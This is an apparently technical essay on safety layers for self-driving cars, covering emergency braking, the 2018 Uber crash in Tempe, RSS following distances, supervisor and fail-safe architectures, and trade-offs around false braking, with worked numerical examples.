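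The platform brakes this late so that it seldom interferes with a planner that is working properly. A planner that had detected the pedestrian and was set to brake gently, at 2 m/s², would have started 48 m away. If the car is still approaching at full speed at 16 m, the planner has probably missed something. But braking late leaves little margin. On the slippery wet road from the earlier examples, the car would still hit the pedestrian at 33 km/h.

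The brake also has to work out which objects are in the car's path. On a bend with a 50 m radius, a signpost 20 m straight ahead of the car is about 4 m to the side of its path. The platform can calculate the path from the speed and yaw rate it already measures. But these measurements don't show when the road is about to bend, so a car parked on the outside of the bend can look like an obstacle until the steering turns.

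### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking from the factory. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's driver assistance was inactive because it was designed to switch off during tests of Uber's system.

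Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or continue along the neighbouring lane.

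Uber had also limited its own braking to 7 m/s² and the jerk to 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

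The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

With these limits, the car needed much more warning to stop in time. The table shows how many seconds before an unbraked impact the system had to recognise the danger, at the latest, for the car to stop in time. It assumes a dry road and a speed of 20 m/s, close to the car's actual speed.

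| Braking | Latest moment |
|---|---|
| Full dry grip, immediately | 1.3 s |
| 7 m/s², immediately | 1.4 s |
| 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 2.1 s |
| The same, after holding back for one second | 3.1 s |

With 1.2 seconds left, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 km/h. It would also have delayed the car by 0.7 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.4 m/s to cover another metre and possibly get clear. Braking from the same moment within Uber's jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed only to 57 km/h.

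An emergency brake that uses only the gap and closing speed wouldn't have depended on whether the software classified the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle. But Uber's software placed her partly in the car's path only 1.5 seconds before impact. A separate brake triggered at that point would have had about 0.2 seconds to spare for detecting her and building up brake pressure. This estimate doesn't show whether the Volvo's own sensors would have recognised her at night.

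Uber later allowed automatic braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about an improved planner. The NTSB also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture and its decision to remove the second operator from its test cars, so an emergency brake was one of several missing protections.

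### A rule for the distance ahead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye engineers proposed in 2017, intervenes earlier than an emergency brake. It requires enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, use its formula for the smallest safe gap, to which they add a margin for poor visibility. Without that margin, it is

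d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)² / 2b − v_L² / 2b_L

Here v is the car's own speed and v_L is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at ā during the response time ρ and then brakes at b. The vehicle ahead brakes at up to b_L.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, ā = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and b_L = 8 m/s². The car covers 10.25 m while responding and 36.75 m while braking, and the vehicle ahead stops within 25 m. The safe gap is therefore

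10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m

For a standing pedestrian, v_L is zero, and at 50 km/h the same assumptions give a distance of about 26 m. A platform that brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as the gap falls below this distance stops more than 2 m short of the pedestrian, even with half a second of delay.

According to Yang and colleagues, a vehicle that makes the response the rule prescribes never causes a collision, though it can still be in one, for instance if another driver hits it from behind. This guarantee also depends on the assumed values. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car can brake at only 1.96 m/s². If the vehicle ahead has the same limit, the safe gap at 20 m/s is 21 m. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 98 m. The vehicle ahead is usually on the same snow, but it may have better tyres or reach a cleared stretch of road. No formula gives the value to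 use, so the designer has to choose one in this range.

### A simple controller that takes over

A distance rule determines when to brake, but not how to stay in the lane while stopping. In a Simplex architecture, the verified safety layer can be a complete controller that steers as well as brakes. It must take over while it can still avoid a collision. If this simple controller needs 0.2 seconds to take over and brakes at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must switch to it at least 37 m before a stationary obstacle.

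Simplex assumes that engineers can work out in advance which states the simple controller can recover from. This is difficult on a public road, because recovery depends on what other people do. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a "safety supervisor" that also estimates risk while the car is driving.

Their supervisor has its own highly reliable sensors, which they expect to resemble those of today's emergency braking systems. One part of it watches the planner, and another continuously plans a safe manoeuvre so that it is ready to take over. The supervisor takes control under two sets of conditions:

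- *Internal conditions* concern the planner and the platform. They include an error message from the planner, or a car that isn't following the trajectory the planner sent.
- *External conditions* concern the traffic. The supervisor estimates the risk over the next few seconds and acts if this exceeds a threshold and the planner hasn't started a safety manoeuvre of its own.

The external conditions can catch faults that produce no error message. The planner also monitors the supervisor. If the supervisor stops sending a regular "live" signal, the planner itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, since the car no longer has a backup.

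The design covers hardware failures and programming errors in the planner better than it covers a missed pedestrian. Törngren and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for such limits of perception. Simpler, more defensive perception in the supervisor might catch some obstacles the planner misses, but it could also create new hazards by reacting to obstacles that aren't there. A main lesson Törngren and colleagues draw from their work is that it is difficult to write conditions that cover every relevant hazard. Their position paper has no test results, so it supports the reasoning behind supervisors but not their effectiveness.

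*One Stack to Rule them All* (Ochs, Doll and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller intervention, which the team uses in the software for its research shuttles and cars. Programs called guards check each trajectory against constraints and the latest data on the surroundings. If a trajectory breaks a constraint, the guard keeps the path but replaces the speeds with a braking profile. Once the violation ends, the guard accelerates the car back to the planned speed. A guard starts in its braking state, so the car can't set off until the guard has found the trajectory acceptable. Guards are easy to add to an existing planner, but they can't help if the path is wrong and braking comes too late.

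### Releasing a plan only if a stop can follow it

The stored stopping path described earlier lets the platform stop after losing its planner, but the platform checks only whether the car can follow it. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Matthias Althoff in Munich, adds a check against other road users. The safety layer works roughly as follows:

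1. It calculates all the places that other road users could reach through any legal behaviour, allowing for measurement errors.
2. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the planner's trajectory, avoids all of these places and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standstill.
3. If it finds one, the car may follow the planner up to the branching point. If not, the car follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check.

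Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing ahead. The layer can release the next 0.3 seconds of driving, in which the car covers 4 m, if the car can still stop before the crossing afterwards. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 m to stop, so the planner stays in control until the car is 20 m from the crossing. If the pedestrian could still legally step out at that point, the car starts to brake. This doesn't depend on the planner's predictions being correct, because the layer accounts for every legal movement.

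Under these assumptions, the car never causes an accident, but this guarantee depends heavily on how the software defines legal behavior. If its rules exclude pedestrians stepping into traffic outside a crossing, the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who does. The scenarios in Pek's thesis do include jaywalking pedestrians.

The layer went through more than a hundred tests in a BMW 7 Series, and further tests in simulation with recorded traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored other road users. The driving tests make the thesis stronger evidence than simulation alone would. However, the road users in those tests included simulated vehicles and pedestrians, which no camera had to detect. The results are good evidence that the layer can contain planning errors, but they don't show that it catches missed detections.

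Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that checks of this kind are too cautious. When a car is about to overtake a slower one in the next lane, the slower car might change lanes. Within a few seconds, the places it could reach cover both lanes, so the check keeps the faster car behind it. Human drivers overtake anyway, because the slower car can't be in both lanes at once and they can react to whichever lane it takes.

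Da, who works for the self-driving company QCraft, therefore proposes that the planner prepare a response to each possible future instead of one trajectory that is safe in all of them. The responses must be the same until the car has had time to tell the futures apart. A mathematical proof shows that this avoids collisions if the predictions include what actually happens and the car keeps observing its surroundings. Da tested the planner in simulation.

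Because of that condition, the objection applies less to a safety layer. Da accepts that a car that loses its sensors after making a plan can't react to anything new, so its trajectory is safe only if it avoids every place other road users could reach. A platform whose planner has just failed may be in this position. Pek also found that the layer did not make the car overly cautious in recorded traffic. The dispute is probably more about how to plan ordinary driving than about how to secure a final stop.

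### Changing a request as little as possible

Taking over completely from the planner discards the parts of its plan that were correct. A filter such as Toyota's for drifting cars instead makes the smallest change that satisfies its constraints:

u = the value in U(x) for which |u − r| is smallest

Toyota's constraints concern only stability, but designers can add others if the platform has some knowledge of obstacles. For example, a car at 50 km/h that has to stop within 18 m must brake at 5.4 m/s² or more. If the planner requests zero acceleration, the filter changes the request to −5.4 m/s², but it leaves a request for −6 m/s² unchanged.

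However, such a filter lets the planner go right up to the boundary, where a small error in the measured distance or estimated grip can cause the vehicle to hit the obstacle instead of stopping in time.

Yang and colleagues published a set of constraints in July 2026 that such a filter could use. Their envelope is the intersection of three sets:

- *Friction.* Braking and cornering together must stay within the friction circle.
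- *Following distance.* The gap must satisfy the RSS formula, with the car's braking tied to the road surface and an extra margin for poor visibility.
- *Lane.* The car must be able to stop drifting sideways before it reaches the edge of the lane.

The lane constraint can catch a gentle steering fault that an ordinary acceleration limit would miss. In the earlier example, a steady sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s² carried the car to the lane marking in 2.3 seconds. If the response takes 0.3 seconds, the constraint acts about 2 seconds after the fault begins, only just in time. It acts earlier on a slippery road, and earlier still if the car is braking, because braking leaves less grip for stopping the sideways movement.

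A vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, selects the values for friction and visibility. Every two seconds, it classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from a camera image. The controller runs 20 times a second and doesn't wait for the model. At 90 km/h the car travels 50 m between the model's updates, and the model takes more than a second to produce each answer.

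All of the tests ran in the CARLA driving simulator. In the hardest ones, a vehicle ahead braked to a stop on a dry, wet or snowy road. The table gives the share of runs in which the car stayed in its lane and stopped safely.

| Controller | Wet road, rain at night | Snow | All runs, including dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope | 50% | 6% | 52% |
| Envelope fixed for a dry road and clear view | 94% | 50% | 82% |
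| Envelope adapted to the conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each controller completed 54 runs. The fixed envelope helped a good deal, but it permitted too much braking and steering on snow. This is evidence that the limits should depend on the road, but it doesn't test a filter on somebody else's planner, because Yang and colleagues used their own controller, which plans within the envelope from the start. They also trained and tested the vision-language model on images from the simulator. After this training, it classified 98.3% of the test images correctly in all four categories, compared with only about 43% for larger versions without the training. A real snowy road may look different enough to cause errors, and mistaking it for a dry one would loosen the envelope while the car is on a slippery surface.

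*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) corrects the trajectory rather than the final command. The program sits between the planning and control software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and checks each trajectory against Chinese traffic law written as formulas. It calculates how far the trajectory is from breaking a rule. If this margin falls below a threshold, the program finds the earliest point where that happens and changes whichever quantity, such as speed or position, would increase the margin most.

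In one of their examples, the planned trajectory carries the car over the stop line as the traffic light turns red. The program moves the position planned for six seconds later back by 7.7 m and leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged. The change is small, but the program has no model of the planner or of how position and speed depend on each other, so the control software has to turn the altered trajectory into a drivable motion.

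At one simulated junction, Apollo obeyed the rules in 40 of 100 runs without the program and in up to 99 with it. At a busy T-junction, it improved only from 45 to 55. Corrections averaged less than 1 m, and checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. But at the junctions with the largest gains, Apollo's problem was excessive caution at a green light, so the results are stronger evidence of better compliance with traffic law than of fewer collisions. Sun and colleagues also assume that the sensor data are accurate, so the program can't account for a pedestrian whom the perception software missed.

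### How much should the platform know?

Behere and Törngren's choice between a dumb platform and one with limited intelligence becomes harder once the platform has outward-facing sensors. The best argument for adding them is that they let the platform catch requests that are smooth but wrong. In Tempe, the planner's software had more than five seconds of data on the woman but misinterpreted it. A simple, separate braking system might have reduced the impact speed or avoided the collision, even with far less information than the planner had.

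An emergency brake that misses many pedestrians can still be useful if it tends to miss different ones from the planner. Suppose the planner misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and the brake misses one in 20. If the misses are independent, both fail about once in 2 million encounters, and the brake prevents 95% of the collisions the planner would otherwise cause. But the two may share blind spots, such as people in dark clothing at night. If the brake misses half of the pedestrians whom the planner misses, both fail once in 200,000 encounters, and the brake prevents half of those collisions. That is still a large benefit, but a maker who multiplied the two failure rates would overstate the safety of the system tenfold.

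The strongest argument against a more intelligent platform is false braking. Suppose a fleet's planner misses a pedestrian once in 10 million km, and the emergency brake activates without reason once in 10,000 km. There are then 1,000 false activations for each one that is needed. If one false activation in 5,000 seriously injures somebody, the brake is clearly worthwhile. If it is one in 500, the brake causes two serious injuries for each collision it could prevent. These rates are invented, but they show that a maker has to measure how often the planner misses a pedestrian and how often a false activation injures somebody, as well as how often false activations occur.

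Unneeded braking matters in practice, as cases such as Zoox's recall for unexpected hard braking show. Uber feared false alarms, so it made its system hold back braking for a second, which left the system less able to respond to real emergencies. A brake that activates too often may therefore do further harm by giving its makers a reason to weaken it.

In simulations by Sun and colleagues, performance fell sharply when the safety layer became too sensitive. At one junction, with the threshold at 0.9, the safety layer changed 3.6% of the trajectories and the car obeyed the rules in 96 of 100 runs. With the threshold at 1.0, it changed 43% of the trajectories and the car obeyed the rules in only 35 runs. The simulations tested traffic rules, so the numbers don't apply to emergency braking. But a maker should expect that a slightly more cautious setting can perform much worse.

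Perception also makes the platform harder to verify. The rate limiter described earlier has few enough possible inputs for an engineer to test them all. A check that receives the positions and speeds of ten objects, as forty 16-bit numbers, has 2⁶⁴⁰ possible inputs. A mathematical proof can still cover the RSS formula or a fail-safe trajectory, but it can't show that the distance used in the formula matches the real distance, because nobody can write down exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian.

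These arguments favour giving the platform a separate emergency brake with narrow powers rather than a second planner. The brake should have its own sensor, react only to objects in the car's path, and never steer. If its perception fails, the motion limits should keep working. The brake's settings should depend on where the car drives. A slow urban shuttle often meets pedestrians, and a false stop is usually minor if the passengers are seated, so the brake can act early. On a motorway, pedestrians are rare and hard braking is dangerous, so the brake should wait for stronger evidence and release quickly if the obstacle disappears from the data. Even if it uses all the available grip, a false activation that lasts half a second slows the car by only 14 km/h.

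Supervisors and fail-safe trajectories can do more than this brake, but they need maps, predictions and a view in every direction. They fit better on a separate computer above the platform, where their errors can't disable the platform's simple limits. Uber replaced the factory emergency brake with a human operator, who was looking at her phone when she needed to brake. Carmakers that supply vehicles for conversion should also keep the factory brake working until the developer has shown that its replacement reacts at least as quickly.
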